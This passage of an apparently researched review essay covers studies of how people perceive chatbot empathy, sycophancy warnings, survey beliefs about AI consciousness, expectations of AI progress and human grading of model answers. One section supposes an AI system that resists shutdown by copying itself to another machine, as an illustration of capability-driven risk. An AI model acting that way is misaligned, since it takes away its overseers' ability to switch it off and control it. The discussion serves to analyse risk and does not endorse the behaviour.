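MIT News also describes a feedback loop in which conversations became increasingly positive when people thought the chatbot was caring and increasingly negative when they thought it was manipulative. The published figures support the claim about manipulative chatbots much better. With GPT-3, when users thought the chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's became more negative on both of the researchers' measures. When users thought it was caring, only the chatbot's messages became more positive, and on only one measure. These comparisons grouped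 people by what they had concluded about the chatbot, so some may have decided it was manipulative because the conversation went badly.

### What an AI label costs

A suspicious user may type different things and so get different replies. Studies in which everyone receives a single written reply avoid this problem.

Rubin and colleagues ran nine such studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. A student's plan to repeat one of the studies, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the original effect as 0.34 standard deviations. By the calculation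 used for Cohn's synthetic voice, a random person who believed in a human author would give a higher rating than one who believed in an AI author about 60% of the time.

The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I feel your sadness" means much less if its author can't feel sad. But a reader can judge from the text alone whether a reply shows an understanding of why she is upset, so it matters less who wrote it.

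Labels can also affect judgements unrelated to feeling. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, but had no effect on how comprehensible people found the advice. Advice labelled "human + AI" scored no better than advice labelled "AI". If readers had simply trusted people more than AI, they should have rated the joint advice between the human advice and the AI advice.

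### How the words can still win

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separately varied who wrote a reply and who participants were told had written it. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, labeled correctly or incorrectly. The AI's replies made people feel more heard and understood, but the AI label made them feel less so. When the labels were correct, AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard and understood.

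Suppose that *c* is the advantage of the AI's wording and *ℓ* is the cost of the label. An openly labelled AI reply then beats an openly labelled human reply by

*c* − *ℓ*.

In Yin's study, the advantage of the AI's wording and the penalty for labelling a reply as AI roughly cancelled out. The wording had a larger advantage in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated how compassionate each reply was from 1 to 5.

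| Human authors | Gap without labels (*c*) | Gap with labels (*c* − *ℓ*) | Cost of labels (*ℓ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members of the public, chosen for their empathy** | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| **Volunteers from a crisis line** | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Labels cut the AI's lead by more than half in both experiments but never removed it. Since readers in the labelled condition saw whether a person or the AI wrote each reply, *ℓ* also includes any extra credit they gave a reply for being human. The crisis volunteers were at some disadvantage because they were trained to talk to callers by phone. The raters were bystanders, and someone in distress may value different things.

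In a final experiment, 58 people who knew which replies the AI had written still rated them as more understanding (3.23 compared with 2.99) and more caring (3.24 compared with 2.69). The gap was larger for caring, which most experts think an AI can't do. But the questions were about what each reply expressed. People can call a sympathy card caring without thinking that the card cares, and they may have rated the AI's replies in the same way.

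Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, compared ChatGPT with 13 experts, mostly clinical psychologists, who knew they were competing against it. Each side answered 18 short scenarios from couple therapy, and a panel of 830 Americans read the best answers. The panel correctly identified 56% of the experts' answers and 51% of ChatGPT's, so they were little better than guessing. They also rated how understanding, caring and suitable each answer was, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1. The averages varied much more with who people thought the author was:

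| | Reader thought a therapist wrote it | Reader thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT wrote it** | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| **A therapist wrote it** | 28.8 | 22.7 |

ChatGPT's answers did better whichever author readers believed had written them, and answers credited to a therapist did better whoever had actually written them. However, readers guessed the author rather than being told, and some probably guessed "therapist" because they already liked the answer. The table therefore can't show how much a label would lower an answer's rating, but Rubin's and Yin's experiments can.

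ChatGPT's answers were also nearly twice as long. Hatch and colleagues scored the answers' empathy with software, and ChatGPT's advantage shrank from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations after they adjusted for length and the kinds of words used. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 36 answers, but it is plausible that readers partly mistook fuller answers for more understanding ones.

People may prefer a human even when they think the AI writes better. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose before each reply whether it would come from a person or an AI. Participants chose the person between 57% and 62% of the time in the first three studies. When they chose the AI, they rated its replies as more empathetic and thought their author had put in more effort.

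The AI's lead in empathy depended heavily on the quality of the human replies. In the first two studies, five undergraduates each wrote 40 of them. When Wenger and colleagues used replies from crisis volunteers and other good human writers, the lead was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 in the previous study. People who prefer a reply from a person also aren't necessarily misjudging its quality. Someone whose father has died may want another human being to know about it, which better wording can't provide.

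### Errors in both directions

Labeling a reply as AI-written can correct over-attribution, but it may also lead people to attribute too little understanding. The label corrects over-attribution when a reader stops thinking that the author shares her sadness. But if she also starts to think that the author failed to grasp her situation, she may be giving the AI too little credit, because the reply fits her situation as well as it did before she saw the label.

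Yin's participants were unusually well placed to judge the replies' accuracy because the situations were their own. They rated the AI's replies as more accurate than those from people. The AI had evidently picked up a good deal from what they wrote, so a reader who dismissed its reply as empty because it was labeled as AI would be attributing too little comprehension to it, at least in the sense of performing the task well.

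A reader can overestimate and then underestimate the understanding behind a single reply. She might take its length and warmth as signs of deep understanding, then learn that an AI wrote it and decide that it understood nothing. The AI may have correctly identified why she was upset, but written in a warm style that it uses with everybody.

People also generally see AI as unable to truly feel or care (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026). Even the companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities to only 2.15 out of 7. Over-attribution is better described as a risk that depends on the capacity, the wording and what people believe about the source.

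### Disclosure, warnings and lessons

Labelling every chatbot might reduce over-attribution, and legislators have considered requiring it, especially to protect children. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one such label in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, which they had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw a banner above the chat that read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner had no detectable effect on anything they measured.

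Ibrahim and colleagues' result is compatible with the experiments on empathy. Rubin and Yin used labels to make some people believe that an AI had written what they were reading and others believe that a human had, then compared the two groups. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants presumably knew already that they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosure can help someone who would otherwise think that a person is typing, but Lemoine and Dawkins already knew that they were talking to a machine.

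Two other groups saw a stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". One version added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both versions made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood, validated and cared for as those who saw no banner. Neither version reliably made them less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

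The results don't rule out a modest benefit. The strongest warning could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations, more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so this experiment alone can't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

In principle, a warning should work. By Bayes' rule, a user who hears that she was right should update her opinion as follows:

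P(right | approval) / P(wrong | approval) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(approval | right) / P(approval | wrong)].

The researchers had told this chatbot to agree with everyone, so the last fraction was 1 and its approval should not have changed her opinion. But the banner said only that the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong. She could accept that and still think it agreed this time because she was right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. A banner that gave the chatbot's actual rate of approval would be harder to dismiss.

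Knowledge about a chatbot may also fail to change someone's reaction because of what the reply says. A sentence that describes her feelings well can comfort her whatever she believes about its author, just as a song can. An argument also doesn't become weaker because a machine produced it. If the chatbot reminds her that she had warned her friend twice, that still counts in her favour, and she can't learn from a warning about flattery which points on the other side the chatbot left out.

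Lessons about how language models work have had mixed results. The machine video, one such lesson, did not reduce the mental capacities people attributed to language models. This fits Dennett's theory, since knowing how a model produces text doesn't let anyone predict what it will write next.

A short lesson can also make people overconfident. Whichever of Chen's videos people watched, they became more confident on average in their judgements about language models. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that a false sense of understanding a system makes users rely on it more. They also cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy course failed to reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

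Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend changing the model. A chatbot could present the other person's side of a conflict, or ask questions before it takes a position. Users would then get better advice even if they ignored every label.

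## Public belief in AI minds and the perception of AI risk

In most experiments, people rate a chatbot's capacity to feel near the bottom of the scale, but reports about surveys have given a very different impression. The University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, and one of the researchers said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

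*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) surveyed 300 American adults in mid-2023. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The researchers counted the 67% who chose a number above 1 as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. That group would include someone who chose 3 because she was nearly certain that ChatGPT felt nothing. The median rating was only 16, according to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025).

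This way of counting would make many AI researchers look like believers too. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 of them in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), and the median probability they gave that AI systems with subjective experience existed that year was 1%. At least half of those who answered must therefore have said 1% or more, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that the profession is convinced AI is conscious.

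### How the question changes the answer

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans the same 1-to-100 question in the summer of 2024. 57% chose a number above 1, and the median was 6. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people in Poland attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT, also on a 1-to-100 scale.

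Dreksler and colleagues also surveyed 825 American adults, chosen to represent the country. They explained subjective experience as having one's own point of view from which to perceive and feel things, and asked how likely it was that AI systems already had it. The median answer was 5%, very close to the median rating of 6 from about two months later, although the first result sounds like widespread doubt and the second came with a majority of 57%.

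In its repeated Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the research organisation Sentience Institute has asked Americans the simpler question of whether sentient robots or AIs exist now. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which analyses the 2021 and 2023 waves, reports that 18.8% answered yes, 42.2% no and 39.0% not sure. The late 2024 wave, described in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), gave almost the same result.

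| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, US, 2023 | Rate ChatGPT's conscious experience from 1 to 100 | 67% above 1, median 16 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, US, 2024 | The same | 57% above 1, median 6 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, Poland | Rate ChatGPT's conscious experience from 1 to 100 | 74% at least minimal |
| Dreksler and colleagues, US, 2024 | How likely is it that AI systems have subjective experience now? | Median 5% |
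| Pauketat and colleagues, US, 2024 | Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |

The last two questions were about AI in general. More people should have expressed belief in response to these than to a question about ChatGPT, since anyone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious must also think that some AI is.

Some of the variation comes from who took part. Pauketat and colleagues ran the 2024 survey twice, once with 1,099 people who matched the census closely and once with 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. On Prolific, 11% said that sentient AI exists, 64% said it doesn't and 25% weren't sure. Colombatto and colleagues had recruited their 410 American participants from Prolific a few months earlier and got a figure of 57%, though for a different question.

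Uncertainty explains part of the gap, because someone who isn't sure has reason to choose a number above 1. But the unsure and those who said yes together make up only 36%. Many people who would answer "no" to a plain question apparently avoid the bottom of a 100-point scale. They may also understand the words differently. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* notes that non-experts don't understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

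A minority seems to believe strongly in AI consciousness. In the 2024 study, the average rating was 21.5, far above the median of 6, so some people must have given very high ratings. Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper, that answers ranged from a little consciousness to as much as a human has. The 17% who said yes in the representative survey are probably a better estimate of this group's size than the number of people who chose a rating above the lowest point on the scale.

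As chatbots improved, the share of participants who completely denied that ChatGPT was conscious rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference in samples of this size. The second study added a task in which participants received advice, but this can't easily explain the rise in denial, because those who did the task first rated ChatGPT as slightly more conscious. The two samples may still have differed in unmeasured ways.

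### Does using a chatbot make people believe in its mind?

Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. The researchers had expected the opposite, according to Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*. In the university's announcement, Colombatto drew the causal conclusion that "a conversation alone" can lead us to think an agent has a mind.

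A survey taken at one time can't show whether using ChatGPT leads people to think it has a mind. People who already suspect that it does may find it more interesting and so use it more. Or a third factor, such as enthusiasm for technology, may increase both use and belief. Suppose that 60 of 100 enthusiasts use a chatbot often, and that 30% of enthusiasts think it is conscious, whether they use it often or not. Of 100 other people, 20 use it often and 10% think it is conscious, again regardless of use. Then 20 of the 80 frequent users (18 + 2), or 25%, think the chatbot is conscious, compared with 20 of the remaining 120 people (12 + 8), or 17%. Frequent users are more likely to think it is conscious even though using it changed nobody's mind.

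The two samples from 2024 show how misleading such a link can be. On Prolific, 64% of people had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the representative sample, yet a smaller share of the Prolific sample believed in sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who read or watched material about AI more often tended to attribute more mind to it and feel more moral concern for it. The Prolific sample had more of this exposure but scored lower on both. Other differences between the groups outweighed exposure, and the researchers couldn't identify most of them.

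There is better evidence that contact can have some causal effect, since a short demonstration raised ratings in experiments by Jacobs and colleagues. To find out what regular use does, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use or not use a chatbot for several months and measure their beliefs throughout.

### Do people who see a mind fear AI more?

Critics of anthropomorphism often worry about its effect on public debate. The philosopher Adriana Placani argued in 2024 that it is a form of hype, because it exaggerates what AI systems can do, and a fallacy that distorts judgements about responsibility and trust. The strongest version of the criticism is that people who imagine a mind in the machine will fear that it may turn against them and will overlook the companies that built it. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) warn that public fear can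 draw attention away from concrete harms and towards speculative ones.

Some survey results support a link between belief in AI minds and fear of AI. In Dreksler's survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The representative AIMS sample also scored higher than the Prolific sample on both mind perception and perceived threat. But Dreksler's question was about hypothetical future systems, and the AIMS and Prolific samples differed in many other ways.

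Cheng and colleagues have the most detailed data on how people picture present-day AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans on Prolific to give the best metaphor for how AI works, and kept 11,790 answers. About 10% compared AI to a tool, 10% to a brain and 9% to a search engine. Others chose a child (4%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) or a thief (0.5%). One person called it "a tame wolf", describing it as cool but potentially dangerous.

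To measure anthropomorphism, they checked whether human pronouns would fit each metaphor better than "it", much as Ibrahim and colleagues did with people's descriptions of a chatbot. "AI is a teacher" counts as anthropomorphic by this test. The share of such metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Metaphors also became 41% warmer on average. Warmth was measured by how much closer a metaphor's wording was to words such as "friendly" than to words for coldness.

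People who used anthropomorphic or warm metaphors for AI tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it. Demographics and frequency of use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the perceptions measured from them raised this to 21%. This suggests that seeing something human in AI does not mainly make people afraid. However, "thief" is also a human image and it predicted less trust, so whether a human-like picture of AI is frightening seems to depend on the kind of human people have in mind.

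A metaphor is weak evidence of belief, however. Cheng and colleagues had asked people for one, and someone who compares AI to a fairy godmother may not think it means well. The automatic scoring also produced some odd results, rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Averaging thousands of answers reduces the effect of individual errors, but the average could still be biased if the method regularly misclassifies a common kind of answer.

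Colombatto and colleagues asked participants directly about the mental states they attributed to ChatGPT. Participants also decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general (*r* = .25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice. Those who thought it more capable of feelings such as joy and guilt followed its advice slightly less. Belief in its intelligence strongly predicted following the advice.

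So people can say they trust a chatbot because it seems to have a mind and still doubt its answers. These findings are correlations, and Chen and colleagues' experiment with videos suggests the opposite about stated trust.

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 AIMS data to study support for measures ranging from slowing AI development to banning some systems. People were more likely to support such measures if they saw more risk in AI or trusted government more, and less likely to if they trusted AI companies and AI technology.

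It is tempting to join these findings together. If people who see a mind in AI trust it more, and people who trust it want less regulation, then seeing a mind should go with wanting less regulation. But correlations don't chain in this way unless they are very strong. If *a* is the correlation between seeing a mind and trust, and *b* the correlation between trust and support for regulation, then the correlation between seeing a mind and support for regulation can be anywhere between

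*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = .25, as in Colombatto's study, and a generous guess of *b* = −.5, the range is about −.96 to .71. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the two findings about whether people who see a mind in AI want more regulation or less. Researchers have to measure mind perception and support for regulation in the same people and compare them directly.

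### Who gets the blame?

Critics also complain that people will blame the machine instead of its makers. In Dreksler's survey, strong majorities of both the public and AI researchers agreed that an AI system with subjective experience should be held accountable for its actions. This gives the critics some support, because a company could benefit if the public blamed its product. But people can hold both responsible, as they do when an employee and an employer share the blame for an accident.

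Americans in general still seem aware that people make AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. The most common fears were job loss (64%) and people becoming dependent on AI for their thinking (56%). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, respondents worried far more often about people using AI for crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting on its own. It also reports that 71% wanted regulation, while only 15% trusted AI companies to manage what they build.

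These answers make it unlikely that fantasies about hostile machines dominate public concern. The minority who see a mind in AI may still be less inclined to blame its makers. To test that, researchers could describe an accident caused by an AI system, vary whether the description gives the system feelings, and ask people to divide the blame.

### Does calling the ability an illusion hide the danger?

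The opposite complaint is that people who dismiss AI's abilities as an illusion will underrate its risks. Arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous usually depend on its capabilities and goals, and don't require it to be conscious.

An AI system might run a company's computers with the goal of keeping a service online. If an engineer switches the system off, the service will stop. A system that can plan well enough to foresee this may try to prevent it, for example by copying itself to another machine. It can do this without fearing death or resenting the engineer, because it only has to predict what would probably happen if it were switched off and choose actions that serve its goal.

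"Goal" here has the modest sense in which Dennett's chess program wants to win. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, without implying human-like intentions or moral responsibility. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* observes that one can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with matching beliefs and goals. Some philosophers infer from such successful predictions that the beliefs and goals are real. The argument about danger does not depend on that inference, because if an engineer correctly predicts that a system will resist being switched off, the resistance is a problem whether or not the system's goals are real.

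Many people seem to think that real ability requires feeling. In Dreksler's survey, a majority of the public said that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The survey found no such majority among AI researchers for any ability it listed. Someone who shares the public's view and hears that AI feels nothing may conclude that it can't do these jobs, and so underestimate both its usefulness and the harm it could do.

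Most people who rated ChatGPT in 2024 distinguished between intelligence and feelings. On a scale of 1 to 100, Colombatto's participants gave it an average of 59 for abilities such as planning, reasoning and memory, but only 12 for feelings. The scale has no correct answer, so nobody can say whether 59 was too high or too low.

The metaphors for AI that Cheng collected are slight evidence that people underestimate it. The competence they implied fell by 8% on average between 2023 and 2024, while the models were getting better. But the fall may reflect which metaphors people chose more than how capable they thought AI was. Comparisons with computers and search engines, which score highly for competence, became rarer, while comparisons with friends and children became more common. A person may call AI a friend because she has found it more useful than a search engine.

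People who underrate AI's abilities don't always see less risk in it. A patient who thinks chatbots understand nothing is less likely to fear that AI will outwit its owners. But she may be very worried to learn that her hospital uses one, because she is more likely to fear that it will make a stupid mistake.

### What AI company staff expect

Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults surveyed had similar views of what AI could already do. This suggests that the public was not dismissing AI's abilities, since the people who work with it most closely would then probably have rated them much more highly.

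In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The agreement about the present counts against the idea that most Americans think AI's abilities are an illusion. The gap in expectations is harder to interpret. Staff may see newer models before the public does, and they know from their own work how quickly the models have improved. But they may have joined an AI company because they already expected rapid progress, and many would gain financially from it. If they are right, most of the public is underrating how powerful AI will soon be, and is probably underrating any risks that grow with that power.

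Part of the gap may come from differences in people's jobs. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Both groups could be describing their own work accurately. A nurse who saves ten minutes on paperwork and a programmer who finishes a week's work in a day have good reason to expect different things by 2030.

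In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The public's lower concern about unemployment therefore seems to follow from lower expectations of AI, and to need no separate explanation based on how people think about minds. People may reason differently about other risks, such as loss of control.

### The dispute over seemingly conscious AI

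Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, thinks the appearance of consciousness in AI is itself a danger. In a 2025 essay he used the term "seemingly conscious AI" for systems that would show the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He feared that many people would believe these systems were conscious and campaign for their rights and welfare, and he urged developers not to build them. Dreksler and colleagues quote his description of research on AI welfare as "premature, and frankly dangerous".

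Other researchers argue that AI welfare deserves attention now. If a system might realistically be able to suffer, they think its developers should take precautions before anyone is certain. Anthropic has begun to assess possible welfare concerns about its models. Supporters of this view can accept that people often see feelings where there are none, but they argue that ignoring a system that does suffer could also be a very serious mistake.

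Both sides are weighing one error against another, so the rule for the predator in the bush applies again. Here *F* is the harm of giving moral consideration to a system that feels nothing, *M* is the harm of denying it to one that does feel, and the threshold is still *F*/(*F* + *M*). Somebody who thinks *M* is nine times as large as *F* should give a system moral consideration once they see a 10% chance that it feels.

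Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and AI researchers how confident they would have to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among the researchers. If people were weighing the two errors in this way, a threshold of 67% would mean they thought *F* was about twice as large as *M*. They may have reasoned differently, but their answers are much closer to Suleyman's priorities than to those of the welfare researchers. The public put the chance that today's systems have subjective experience at 5%, and the AI researchers put it at 1%, both far below the thresholds they gave.

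A large movement for AI rights therefore looked unlikely in 2024. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and rights to computing resources, even for a system they were confident had experience. They were much less willing to protect the welfare of such systems than to protect animals or the environment. This could change, as the public's median probability that AI has subjective experience rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100.

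Many Americans support a ban on developing sentient AI, but how many depends heavily on the survey. In the representative AIMS sample of 2024, 66% supported a ban. In Dreksler's survey, only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban and 41% disagreed. AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, while Dreksler's scale had a midpoint and a "don't know" option. Counting only people who took a side in Dreksler's survey raises support to 31/(31 + 41), or 43%, still far below 66%. Differences in wording or in the samples must account for the rest.

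Such a ban would not solve Suleyman's problem anyway, because a developer could obey it and still build a system that seemed conscious. Today's low levels of belief don't show that he is wrong to worry either, because, as *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* points out, most current language models don't claim to be sentient, and some deny having feelings when asked. People might answer the same surveys very differently if developers trained their chatbots to insist that they could suffer. Training them to deny it would help keep public belief low even if the denial were false, which is the mistake that welfare researchers want to avoid.

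## Human grading of AI answers

When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, researchers can check whether the person who graded the answer noticed. They have no similar check for the public's average rating of 59 out of 100 for ChatGPT's intelligence, so nobody can say whether that rating was too high. Researchers use grades of individual answers to compare models, and developers also use them to train models.

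### Scores, votes and expert marking

The simplest grade is a single score, such as 4 out of 5 for overall quality. Scores are quick to collect, but a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a lenient rater's 4.

Pairwise votes avoid this problem. The rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. To turn many votes into a ranking, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength. If chatbot A has strength *a* and chatbot B has strength *b*, A wins with probability

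P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

A chatbot that leads another by 0.4 in strength wins about 60% of the votes between them. The best-known public ranking based on such strength scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors typed a request, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and voted.

Expert grading takes far longer. For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an AI system's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, with a paid professional's. They count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%.

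Experts often disagree with one another, though. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a study in which 28 graders of computing students shared a marking scheme and still showed almost no agreement. They were also inconsistent when they re-marked work they had already graded. In a British medical examination, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. All of these graders were marking work by people, which they had long experience of judging.

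### The calibration gap

Someone who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could judge answers this way. Participants saw a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

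The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well people's confidence in a model's answers matches its accuracy and how well the model's own confidence does. In one illustration, where the correct answer was A, the model's confidence in answer C was 0.46 and the user's was 0.95.

A single answer can't show whose confidence is better calibrated, so the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence. They then averaged the mismatch between confidence and accuracy:

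calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share right|.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gave five answers a confidence of 0.8, and four of those were right; it gave the other five 0.4, and two were right. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. A user who was 90% confident in every answer has a calibration error of |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.3, so the gap between the user's error and the model's is 0.3.

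This user also can't tell which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measured that ability separately, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, the user scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the model scores 17/24, or 0.71. In the real experiment, the models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read their explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but readers received very little of it.

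On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident in the models' answers. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right overall. Someone used to a chatbot that is right nine times in ten would reasonably have high expectations and so look overconfident here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

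In a further experiment, the researchers found that long explanations (roughly 60 to 115 words) made people more confident than short ones (about 24 to 34 words), which in turn made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra words did not help people identify right answers. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

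Trusting a longer explanation is reasonable when a person wrote it, because few people can write a hundred sensible words about a subject they don't know. Length is weaker evidence of knowledge when the writer is a language model, because it can write a hundred words in favour of any of the four options.

Expressions of doubt lowered readers' confidence, and "I am not sure" lowered it more than "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. These cases were selected from existing data, so they don't show how people would respond to a chatbot that always matched its wording to its confidence. People might learn to rely on the warnings, or stop noticing them.

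### Assertive answers and the errors they hide

Raters paid to look for mistakes can be misled in the same way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers score 900 answers for overall quality and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although most users would presumably prefer no answer to a false one.

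Effort probably explains the difference. Anyone can see that a chatbot has refused, but checking a fact means looking it up. Raters also agreed much more about refusals than about facts (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Hosking and colleagues then gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The online workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

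The researchers did the careful checks themselves and knew what they expected to find, so those checks are not a perfect standard. The raters' scores are harder to interpret. Their scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated strongly (*r* = 0.68), but good answers may simply sound more assertive.

Another part of the study shows that raters' opinion of an answer's relevance can affect their opinion of its accuracy. Some answers responded to the wrong request, for example with a product description instead of a news summary. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. Presumably, a good impression can also make raters miss real errors.

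### Correcting a ranking for style

In 2024 the Chatbot Arena team tried to remove the influence of style from its ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). They added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = *a* − *b* + *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + *g*₃*x*₃ + *g*₄*x*₄.

Each *x* is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each *g* is an estimate of how much that difference sways voters. The strengths *a* and *b* then describe how the chatbots would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

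Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first. The small models had apparently ranked high partly because their answers were long and neatly formatted.

The correction can also take away credit that a chatbot has earned. A longer answer may contain padding or a step that the shorter one left out, and the equation counts both as style. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of content by having someone rewrite the same answer at several lengths, without changing its content, and comparing the votes.

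### From a few right answers to general ability

People grade a few of a model's answers but usually want to know how it will do on everything else. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make this judgement the *human generalization function*. It takes what someone has seen a model get right or wrong and returns their belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

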